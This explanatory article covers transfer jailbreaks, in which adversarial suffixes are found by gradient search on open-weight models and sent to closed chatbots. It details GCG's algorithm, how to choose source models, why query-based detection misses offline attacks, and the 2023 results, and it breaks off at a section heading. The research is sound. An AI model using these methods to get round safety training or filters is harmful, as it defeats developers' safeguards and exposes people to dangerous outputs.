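# Adversarial attacks found on open-weight models that transfer to closed models

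## What a transfer attack is and what open weights add to it

A transfer attack on an AI model is an input that someone computes using one model and then gives, unchanged, to another. Transfer attacks on chatbots usually go from an open-weight model to a closed one. Anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and run or modify it. People can use a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, only through its developer's app or programming interface. Both kinds of model refuse some requests, such as a request to build a website that steals passwords. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway.

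The founding case is *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran a computer search on Vicuna, a model they had downloaded, and found short, mostly nonsensical strings called adversarial suffixes. When they added one to the end of a request that ChatGPT normally refuses, ChatGPT often answered, even though they had no access to its weights. A single suffix could also work on many different requests, which makes the attack universal.

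### What the holder of the weights can compute

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of typically about 30,000 to 150,000 entries. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes the probabilities again. The probability of a whole phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In an invented example, a model that has just read a request for a phishing site might assign a probability of 0.9 to "I" (the start of "I can't help with that") and 0.001 to "Sure".

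Refusal training makes those numbers so lopsided. Models first learn from internet text, and at that stage they rarely refuse anything. Developers then train them on example conversations and on people's judgements of which answers are better, refusals included. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on Tulu 3, an open-weight family with a separate version for each stage of training. On the base model, each of three kinds of jailbreak succeeded on all 200 test requests within ten steps. After the first stage of further training, the success rates fell to between 31% and 50%. Later stages undid some of this improvement. Ready-made jailbreak templates, the least resource-intensive of the three attacks, worked on 50% of requests after the first stage and 90% after the last.

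Refusal training makes unwanted continuations less likely but still possible. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt exists that will bring it out. An attacker still has to search for that prompt, and access to the model's weights helps with the search.

An attacker who has a model's weights can measure how close the model is to complying with a request. The usual measure is the probability that the reply will begin with an agreeable phrase that repeats the request, because a model that begins this way tends to go on to comply. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, so it is about 9.2 when the probability is one in 10,000 and about 0.7 when it is one in two. The attacker looks for suffix tokens that lower the loss.

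Trying every possible swap is impractical. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow 600,000 single-token swaps, and a search may need hundreds of swaps in a row. Attackers can narrow the search with the gradient, which is the set of slopes of the loss, one for each possible token at each position. Calculating all 600,000 slopes takes a single backward pass through the network and roughly as much computation as running the model twice. Each slope estimates whether a swap would help. The estimates are poor because a slope describes a tiny change and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG, a search method from 2023, uses them only to shortlist swaps and then runs the model on those candidates.

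A user of a closed model has none of this. According to OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion*, the user sends a list of messages and gets a completion back. For a while, OpenAI's interface also returned a good deal of information about token probabilities. These cannot replace gradients, but they show whether an attempt is getting closer to working. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped returning probabilities for tokens in the user's own prompt around September 2023. In March 2024, OpenAI closed a workaround, leaving a slower and more expensive one. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user quotes an error message according to which reasoning models do not support token probabilities at all. But another user reports in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two models still return some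 when reasoning is off.

A closed chatbot also often has components besides the model, such as separate filters. In tests for *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), a filter layer stopped many answers after the model had begun to comply.

White-box access usually means that the attacker has the model's parameters and can use them to compute gradients and internal activations. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. NIST defines white-box access more strictly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but gradient searches need only the parameters.

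### From source model to target model

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreaking method as a procedure that takes a practice model, a set of practice requests and a judge of success, and produces ways to alter a request. The attack is direct if the practice model is also the model under attack, and a transfer attack if the two differ. In a transfer attack, the practice model is called the source model (many papers write "surrogate") and the model under attack is called the target model.

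The attacker first chooses source models, and a bad choice can make the attack fail. A source should itself refuse harmful requests, because a string computed on a model with no refusals to overcome is unlikely to overcome another model's. Hayase and colleagues call Mistral 7B, a base model without refusal training, unsuitable as the source for a pure transfer attack. A source should also resemble the target, which is harder to arrange because nobody outside the company can inspect the target. Vicuna was a poor stand-in for Claude 2, where the attack succeeded on only about 2% of requests.

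The attacker then runs the search entirely on their own machines. They can look for a suffix that lowers the total loss across several source models and many requests, so that it doesn't depend on the quirks of one model or request. The attacker then adds the finished suffix to the end of a request, sends it to the target, and checks whether the reply complies.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran through these steps at small scale, with an open model standing in for the closed one. They computed suffixes on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and tried them on a later Qwen model sixteen times its size. On the small model, the attack succeeded on 99% of requests within ten steps. On the large one, the success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, reaching 15%, so more computation on the small model added almost nothing. Both models come from the same developer, so the attack would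 probably transfer less well to another company's product. Still, a 15% success rate is useful to an attacker who can pay for the computing but cannot get the target's weights.

An attacker can instead search for an attack by querying the target repeatedly. Against image classifiers, such query-based attacks can succeed nearly every time with a few thousand queries, but each query is a slight variation on the one before, which makes the attack detectable. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence for image classifiers that stores each user's recent queries, measures how close each new query is to its nearest neighbours, and flags the account if they are too similar. *AdvQDet* (2024) also relies on the similarity between queries. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot catch transfer attacks, because the computation happens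 offline and the target's owner has no sequence of queries to examine.

The closed model's developer doesn't see the attacker developing the attack on an open-weight model, but does see the finished attack arrive and can filter it or block the account. The attacker may also need to try a handful of strings on the closed model before one works, so it is usually more accurate to say that the attack needs "few queries" to that model than "none".

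A transferred string, found without feedback from the target model, may get that model to comply with a request in some way, but it rarely makes the model produce an exact sentence the attacker chose. Hayase and colleagues tested this harder task with 574 harmful strings. Pure transfer failed every time in the four pairings of open models they tried. Their own method, which queries the target and reads its token probabilities, got GPT-3.5 to produce 79.6% of the strings for at most ten cents each. OpenAI has since limited the probability information this method relies on.

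### How to count successes

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds. If a team sends 100 requests with a suffix attached and a judge finds that 40 of the replies comply, the ASR is 40%. The judge may be a person, a word-matching rule or another language model, and its mistakes affect the ASR.

The name "attack success rate" (ASR) is slightly misleading. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, an ASR counts the goals an attacker reached, not the attempts that worked, so the task can be made easier without anyone noticing. Suppose a team has three suffixes, each of which works on 40 of 100 requests, and counts a request as a success if any of the three works. If they all work on the same 40 requests, the ASR is still 40%. If their successes are independent, the expected ASR is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they overlap as little as possible, they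 cover all 100 requests. Zou and colleagues report an ASR on GPT-3.5 of 47.4% with one suffix, and 86.6% when success with any of four suffixes counted. The fourth suffix was the other three joined end to end.

Sending the same input repeatedly has a similar effect, because models usually pick tokens partly at random and their replies vary. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* at only 1% and 392 tries, that comes to 98%. The number 392 is not a fanciful one: Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that allowed one method 392 replies per request and allowed GCG a single reply. They also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no jailbreak at all, and by the any-success count 83% of the requests went through. (Some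 of those requests were hardly harmful, which is a separate problem with the figure.)

The formula holds for a single request, but not for an average over many requests. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Attacks on Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some cases must be far harder than others. A transfer rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how many strings and how many tries it counts.

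### Two readings of openness

People draw opposite conclusions from the fact that strings found on open models sometimes work on closed ones.

On one view, public weights let researchers find and fix flaws that all models share. Security engineers have long evaluated systems on the assumption that attackers know the design, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle, and white-box tests on open models apply it to AI. Some evidence suggests that models do share flaws. *SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on suffixes from three families of open models and produced strings that also worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, both old models by then. It attributes this to a "shared adversarial structure". If that is right, a researcher can learn something about a closed model without access to it and warn its owner. Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their results before publishing.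 In their plain-language summary, they defend full publication by arguing that any dedicated team would have found the same techniques.

The other reading is that public weights let attackers practise against products they cannot inspect. NIST says that because universal suffixes transfer, open-weight models become "feasible attack vectors" against closed systems. It also notes a limit to the comparison with open-source software, since outsiders can often audit code for vulnerabilities but may be unable to do the same with weights. A software bug can usually be traced to a faulty line, whereas a working suffix is evidence of a flaw but not of which of several billion parameters to change. Developers can block a string once it is public, but attackers can repeat the search to find another, and Zou and colleagues doubted whether developers could ever fully patch the problem.

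Both readings depend on transfer. If strings found on open models stopped working on closed ones, attackers could no longer use open models for practice, and researchers would have one less reason to think that a flaw in Llama is also a flaw in Claude. A defence developed on Llama might still carry over as a method. If transfer persists, the dispute is about whether defenders can turn what they learn on open models into protections that hold, given that attackers can download the same models, add the published protections, and practise against those as well.

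## Before July 2023: transfer between image classifiers, and text attacks that mostly failed

### Altered images and separately trained networks

Researchers knew about transfer between image classifiers ten years before anyone published adversarial suffixes for ChatGPT. An image classifier takes an image's pixels and gives a probability for each label on a fixed list. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest pixel change that would make a classifier choose a wrong label. They called the altered images adversarial examples, and the changes were often too small to see.

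To check whether such a flaw was an accident of one network's training, the researchers split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained networks on each. They then altered test images until a network trained on one half got all of them wrong. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half, misread 26.2% of these images. A network trained on the other half misread only 5.9%, still more than the 2.4% error rate caused by random noise of about the same size. These changes were only just large enough to mislead the first network, which left no margin for the differences between networks. When the researchers enlarged the changes from an average of 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where a pixel runs from 0 to 1, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, respectively. Random noise of that size still caused less than 3%.

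Szegedy and colleagues had the training data, which someone attacking a company's classifier usually lacks. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead trained a source model, which they called a substitute, on labels obtained from the target. In one test, they started with 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, used the target to label them, and trained a substitute on the labels. They then added a copy of each image, shifted in a direction in which the substitute's output changed quickly, used the target to label the copies, and retrained. Six rounds of doubling increased the set to 6,400 images.

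The finished substitute was a poor classifier, right on only 67% of ordinary test digits. That hardly mattered. The researchers altered images on it with a one-step method from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

With ε at 0.3, the target classifier, hosted by MetaMind, misclassified 78.72% of the altered images, and 84.24% when the substitute's training had started from 150 MNIST images instead. In attacks using simpler substitutes, each trained with 800 queries, a classifier hosted by Amazon misclassified 96.19% of the images and one hosted by Google misclassified 88.94%.

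The researchers had created these targets by uploading MNIST to each company's service, which trained a classifier on it, so the targets were not products in use. The researchers knew the task exactly and lacked only the model's design and parameters. A shift of 0.3 is also visible, although people can still read the digit.

Papernot and colleagues found a case where transfer worked better than a direct attack. They trained a target on slightly altered images, a defence called adversarial training. Images computed from that target's own gradients misled it 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for images computed on an undefended substitute. The defence had flattened the gradients near ordinary images without removing most of the errors, an effect they called gradient masking. Training on larger alterations cut the transfer rate to 1.31%.

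In all these tests, any wrong label counted as a success. A jailbreaker wants something more specific, and Liu, Chen and colleagues measured how much harder that is in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016). They used 100 photographs and five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 labels. Images altered to fool one classifier made another give a wrong label 61% to 95% of the time. When the researchers chose the wrong label in advance, the second classifier gave that label at most 4% of the time, and larger changes to the images did not help.

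Using several source models helped. The researchers altered each image to raise the average probability that four of the five classifiers gave to the chosen label, then showed it to the fifth. The fifth gave the chosen label to between 11% and 46% of the images, depending on which classifier they held out. They also tried Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. By their own judgement, Clarifai's label was close to the chosen one for 2% of images computed on one source model and 18% of images computed on four. It gave 76% of the four-model images labels unrelated to the picture.

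### Two explanations, both in the data

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries, the sets of images at which each network's label switches. Moving from an MNIST digit in an adversarial direction, they reached the source network's boundary after an average distance of 1.64. The target network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the source's. Their attacks moved images a distance of 5, far enough to cross both. They also counted the independent directions that led to an error. A simple source network had about 44, of which about 25 also worked on the target. For convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the numbers were 15 and 2.

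They then looked for conditions in the data that would cause transfer. To attack models that tell 3s from 7s, they shifted every image towards the other digit, along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. This attack needs no source model. It cut accuracy from 98.2% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99.3% to 43% for a neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. They proved that if a model's internal features roughly preserve this direction, and the model relies on it enough to be accurate, the shift will mislead the model on some inputs.

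Two accurate models can both be vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them, because transfer also requires the models to rely on the same cues. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by changing two pixels at the centre of every digit so that the pair had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model cannot use this cue, since neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, but a quadratic model can, because it multiplies pixels together. Before the change, more than 60% of attacks transferred between the two kinds of model. Afterwards, both were still easy to mislead, but attacks on one did not work on the other.

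*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) proposed that those shared cues are features that are useful but not robust. Suppose each image *x* has a label *y*, either +1 or −1, and a feature *f* turns the image into a number. The feature is useful if the average of *y·f(x)* is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the right label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to every image. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, including faint ones that people cannot see, and an attacker can reverse a faint pattern with a faint change.

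Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog slightly so that an ordinary classifier called it a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looked mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right when they had picked the false labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harsher version, they gave all the images in each class the label of one particular other class, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. The small changes must therefore have carried information that is useful for classifying normal photographs.

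On this account, attacks should transfer. Networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile patterns, so a change that fakes those patterns for one network also fakes them for the others. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training five network designs on a set of images, made with one source model, whose labels looked wrong. The designs that learned most from the set were also misled most often by the source model's adversarial images.

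This account does not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that do not transfer and that a new classifier learns nothing from, so some adversarial examples are quirks of one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that fragile features draw on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Still, later work fits the idea that models learn similar things from the data but store them in mostly different ways. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025), attacks on raw images transferred between classifiers, while attacks on their internal representations almost never did.

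### Why text was harder

All the image attacks rely on small steps. A pixel can become very slightly brighter, and many such changes add up. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute the gradient with respect to those numbers. But a small step along the gradient leads to a point between embeddings that corresponds to no token, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to switch to another token, and the gradient only roughly predicts the effect of that larger change.

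*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used the gradient to rank character swaps. It attacked a classifier that read news articles one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. To estimate the effect of replacing character *a* with character *b*, it subtracted the slope of the loss for *a* from the slope for *b*. One backward pass gave the estimates for every possible swap. The attack could change up to a tenth of the characters, and it misled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when only confident mistakes counted.

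Ebrahimi and colleagues had little success replacing whole words. Changing "good" to "bad" in a film review should change the classifier's answer, so they allowed only replacements with a similar meaning and the same part of speech. Under those rules they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews they tried.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, dropped the requirement to preserve meaning. They left the original text unchanged and put a short string, which could be nonsense, in front of it. They averaged the gradient over a batch of texts so that one string would work on all of them, then ran the model on the most promising candidates to see which lowered the loss. The result is close to an adversarial suffix, except that it comes before the text.

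They also tested transfer, with mixed results. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding the word "nobody", which they found using the averaged gradients of two models, cut a third model's accuracy from 90.88% to 0.50% on pairs where the second sentence does follow. This worked because "nobody" was the word most strongly associated with contradiction in the training set, and all three models had learned that association. On a task where models answer questions about a paragraph, a trigger meant to force one chosen answer to "who" questions worked 48.3% of the time on its source model and between 4.2% and 21.9% on three others. Computing the trigger on two source models lowered its success on the first source to 34.4% and raised the range on the others to between 7.3% and 33.5%. Liu and colleagues had made the same trade-off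 with images.

For text generation they used GPT-2, a language model whose weights OpenAI had published. They computed a six-token trigger on the version with 117 million parameters, and 63 of 100 sampled outputs contained an explicitly racist statement. On the version with 345 million parameters, the same trigger produced such statements in 58% of outputs. The trigger transferred almost completely, but the two versions were sizes of the same model from one developer, and neither had been trained to refuse. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that triggers could also transfer to a model of a different design. Triggers computed on an older type of network reduced the accuracy of a classifier based on Google's BERT by 14% to 51%.

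In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used the same kind of search to study a language model rather than attack it. They looked for added tokens that would bring out what the model had learned before anyone trained it for a particular task. At each step they used the gradient to shortlist 10 or 100 replacements for one token, ran the model on every candidate with a fresh batch of examples, and kept the best. GCG later followed the same pattern. With tokens found this way, the model RoBERTa judged film reviews correctly 91.4% of the time, against 85.2% with a prompt the researchers had written by hand.

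*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA, a method that searches for a prompt and an output at the same time. An auditor writes a scoring function for the behaviour of interest, such as a French prompt with an English continuation, and ARCA looks for a high-scoring pair in which the model is likely to produce the output from the prompt. To estimate the effect of swapping a token, HotFlip and its successors used the gradient only at the current token. ARCA averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens, which gives better estimates for swaps to tokens far from the current one.

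Jones and colleagues ran their searches on open models, including GPT-2, and tried some of the resulting prompts on GPT-3, which OpenAI offered only through its interface. Prompts that produced a failure on GPT-2 often produced a similar one on GPT-3, so transfer from an open language model to a closed one had been shown by March 2023. But the failures were unwanted completions, such as continuing a prompt with a particular senator's name, and did not require overcoming a trained refusal.

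### A negative result, and a new source model

In June 2023, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr, Choquette-Choo et al., 2023) tested attacks of this kind on chat models that had been through safety training. The automated text searches could not reliably break the models. To check whether the models were robust, the researchers also looked for working inputs by brute force, and found some in cases where the automated searches had failed. The search methods were weak, so withstanding them did not show that a model was safe.

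Attacks using images worked much better. Some chat models accept pictures, which a component called a vision encoder turns into numbers for the language model. An attacker can follow the gradient back through the encoder to the pixels and again adjust them in small steps. Carlini and colleagues found that images altered this way easily made such models produce text that their training should have prevented. Attacks that transfer altered images from open models to closed ones came later. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better text searches might give an attacker the same control through words alone. Zou and colleagues published GCG the following month.

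By then researchers also had a much better model on which to search for attacks. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights online. LLaMA was a base model with no refusal training. In March a team from Berkeley and three other American universities trained it further on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on ShareGPT, and named the result Vicuna. Training the 13-billion-parameter version cost around $300.

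Vicuna was distilled from ChatGPT, meaning that it was trained to imitate ChatGPT's outputs. It learned ChatGPT's helpful manner, and because some of the shared conversations contained refusals, it also learned to refuse in much the same words. Researchers could now compute gradients through a chat model that, unlike GPT-2 and LLaMA, declined harmful requests.

Vicuna was also, in effect, a substitute model for ChatGPT, although its makers only wanted a good open chatbot. Papernot and colleagues had copied MetaMind's classifier more deliberately, choosing queries to trace its decision boundary. Vicuna was trained on conversations from ShareGPT, whose users had asked ChatGPT about whatever interested them, and few of those conversations would have tested where ChatGPT starts to refuse.

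## July 2023: suffixes computed on Vicuna work on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zou and colleagues had got an automated search to work on Meta's open chatbot and were discussing the result when one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the same attack on ChatGPT. To their surprise, it worked. The team, from Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published its results on 27 July 2023. A month earlier, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had reported that automated text searches could not reliably break chat models. Zou and colleagues' project page lists Carlini and Milad Nasr, who both worked on that earlier paper, as co-authors of the new one.

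Nearly every part of the method already existed. The paper speculates that nobody had combined the parts earlier because people who attacked text models had mostly tried to fool classifiers. Those attacks must change a text without changing its meaning, which is hard, and adding a string of junk doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. Junk does work as an attack on a chatbot that should refuse, because nothing a user adds to a request for a bomb tutorial makes it right for the model to answer.

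### What the search aims for

The attacker controls only the user's message, which the software places between the developer's instructions and a marker for the start of the reply. GCG changes only the suffix at the end of that message. It leaves the request unchanged because a universal suffix has to work with any request.

The researchers searched for a suffix that makes the model open its answer agreeably, with "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. They chose this over targeting one particular harmful text because a request usually has many possible answers, some of them likelier than the one the attacker wrote down, and because a target text fits only one request. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already used this idea by telling a model to begin its answer with "sure", though this rarely worked by itself.

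The restatement matters because a suffix that changes the subject, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke, could make "Sure" very likely but could hardly make "Sure, here is how to build a bomb" likely.

Write *x* for everything the model reads, including the suffix, and *y*₁ to *y*_H for the tokens of the desired opening. The loss is

L(x) = −ln p(y₁, …, y_H | x) = −Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

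Each term is the model's probability for one token of the opening, given the tokens before it. The search can therefore feed in the request, the suffix and the desired opening together and compute every term in one run, without generating any text.

Suppose an opening has ten tokens, and without a suffix the model gives the first token, "Sure", a probability of 0.001 and each of the other nine 0.9. "Sure" adds 6.91 to the loss and the other nine together add 0.95, for a total of 7.86. If a suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.5 and changes nothing else, the loss drops to 1.64 and the model produces the whole opening about 19% of the time.

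The formula doesn't reward the harmful text that comes after the opening. The attack relies on the model continuing as it began, which it generally does. Zico Kolter, another of the paper's authors, said in his talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Kolter, 2023) that this works much better than pasting in a fake reply in which the assistant has already agreed. He attributed the difference to the model having generated the agreement itself.

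### How GCG finds the suffix

GCG stands for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. A coordinate is one position in the suffix, and the search is greedy because it takes the best swap it finds at each step without looking further ahead. With the paper's settings, it runs as follows:

1. Start with a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens, such as exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives a slope for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For each position, keep the 256 tokens whose slopes promise the largest fall in the loss.
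3. Make 512 candidate suffixes. Each is a copy of the current suffix with one change: a position picked at random now holds a token picked at random from that position's 256.
4. Run the model on all 512 candidates, compute the exact loss for each, and make the best one the new suffix.
5. Go back to the second step, 500 times in all.

The search compares the candidate suffixes only with each other, so the new suffix can be worse than the one it replaces. The researchers therefore kept the suffix with the lowest loss from the whole run.

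The numbers show what the gradient saves. LLaMA-type models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single swaps. The gradient cuts these to 5,120, and the search tests 512 of them, less than a thousandth of the total. Over 500 steps that comes to 256,000 tests for one request on one model. Testing every swap at every step would take 320 million. (In a later plain-language account, also called *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues speak of about 200 candidates per step, so the paper's 512 is evidently not a magic number.)

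The slopes are only a rough guide, so GCG changes one token at a time to keep each candidate close to the point where it computed the slopes. It then uses the exact test to discard bad guesses.

Other methods treat the suffix as a set of adjustable numbers and look for real tokens only at the end, a step Kolter described as very hard. The paper tested two such methods, PEZ and GBDA, which include steps to keep the numbers near real tokens. Neither made a model produce any of the exact harmful strings in the tests.

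AutoPrompt, the 2020 method that GCG most resembles, chooses one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG spreads its tests over all the positions. This change, which the authors call seemingly minor, made a large difference even though they allowed both methods the same number of tests per step.

### Many requests and several models

A suffix from this search fits one request on one model. To make it universal, the researchers added up the losses over 25 requests, and over several models, and searched for one suffix that lowered the total:

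total loss = Σ over models Σ over requests L(request + suffix)

They added up the gradients in the same way, after limiting each to length one so that no single request could dominate the sum. They also found that the search worked better when it started with one request instead of all 25. It then added a second request once the suffix worked on the first, a third once it worked on both, and so on.

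The source models must divide text into the same tokens so that their gradients can be added together. Vicuna and Guanaco, another family of chat models built on LLaMA, do. A closed target model can use different tokens, because the finished suffix is ordinary text that the model splits in its own way. This possible mismatch makes it more surprising that the suffix still works.

With 25 requests and two models, testing one candidate takes up to 50 runs, and a 500-step search takes up to 12.8 million. With four models, the search takes up to 25.6 million. The researchers did two searches with two models and one with four, so finding the three suffixes they used against closed models took at most about 51 million runs of open models. Trying those suffixes on a closed model took at most a few queries per request. Nobody could have run the search on ChatGPT without OpenAI noticing, even at a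 fraction of a cent per query.

### Results on the source models

For its tests, the team built AdvBench, a collection of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. The team wrote 100 strings and 50 requests itself, and had a version of Vicuna without refusal training write more in the same style. The strings test how precisely an attack can control a model's output, since the model has to produce the exact text, which averages 16 tokens. A request counts as a success if the model makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out, and sometimes a person had to judge whether it did. The answer did not have to be correct or useful.

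The success rates below, in per cent, are for attacks on the same model that the search used.

| Model | Search | Exact strings | Requests, one suffix each | 25 requests, one shared suffix | 100 new requests, same shared suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | AutoPrompt | 25 | 95 | 96 | 98 |
| Vicuna 7B | GCG | 88 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | AutoPrompt | 3 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | GCG | 57 | 56 | 88 | 84 |

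Vicuna's refusals were easy to get past. AutoPrompt, a method from 2020, did so nearly as often as GCG, so it would have been enough for the model that mattered most to the transfer results. GCG had a larger advantage in eliciting exact strings and in attacking Llama 2, whose developer, Meta, had put more into safety training.

On Llama 2, a shared suffix worked on 84% of requests that weren't used to compute it, while suffixes computed separately for each request worked on only 56%. This is odd, because a suffix that has to work on only one request should be easier to find. Perhaps a search on one request can end with a suffix that makes the model produce the opening and little else, and adding a second request to the search rules such suffixes out.

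### Results on the closed models

The team then tried its three suffixes on 388 other requests. Two came from searches on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, with different random choices. The third came from a search that added the two Guanaco models of the same sizes. The targets were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Google's PaLM-2, which then powered Bard. The paper's "Claude 1" was Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper model than the main Claude of the time.

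| What the researchers sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Request and an instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
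| Any of the four above (ensemble) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Most people who cite the paper cite the last row, which measures how often an attacker succeeds by trying up to four strings on each request and stopping when one works. The single-suffix rows measure how often a given string works, and no closed model exceeds 47.4% in those rows.

The PaLM-2 figures should be discounted further because PaLM-2 had more chances to comply. The researchers switched off the randomness in the GPT and Claude replies, so each suffix had one chance per request. They left it on for PaLM-2 because that made harmful answers more likely, and they counted a success if any of eight replies complied. In the ensemble, PaLM-2 therefore had up to 32 chances to comply with each request. If every request were equally easy and the eight replies independent, a success rate of 5.4% per reply would be enough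 to produce the 36.1% in the table. Some requests are surely harder than others, so the true rate per reply is higher, but it can't be calculated from the table. The suffixes did have an effect, since PaLM-2 never complied without one in eight replies to each of 388 requests.

Claude 2 answered about 8 of the 388 requests. It answered none without a suffix, so the attack had some effect, but an attacker would find it close to useless. The paper's main example for Claude 2 was not a plain transfer attack, because the researchers first sent a message that replaced some words with others. This got around a filter that Claude's chat page appeared to have, which rejected some requests before the model saw them.

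Joining the suffixes end to end raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 and PaLM-2. GPT-4 often could not interpret the longer string and responded with a request for clarification. This is an early hint that a more capable model may be harder to attack with gibberish for reasons largely unrelated to its safety training.

One of the paper's authors reworded the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5, keeping the suffixes and spending at most 30 seconds on each request. Small changes, such as a different verb at the start, brought the success rate to nearly 100%. The paper reports no figure for the same rewording without a suffix, so we don't know how much the suffixes contributed to this result.

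The paper gives inconsistent success rates for the attack. Its table lists 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but one passage gives 87.9% and 53.6%, and the introduction gives up to 84% for the two models. The difference between the table and the passage hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it determines whether the attack worked on more or less than half of the requests. The passage also describes the suffixes as computed on the two Vicuna models, whereas the table's best figures include the suffix from Guanaco. The passage's higher figures circulated widely, and the security writer Bruce Schneier repeated them to his readers four days after publication.

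The suffixes worked more often on several open models not used in the search than on the closed models, with success rates close to 100%. ChatGLM-6B was more resistant. On Pythia, simply instructing the model to start with "Sure, here's" worked as well as the suffixes, so their success there isn't evidence that the search helped.

### What seemed to govern transfer

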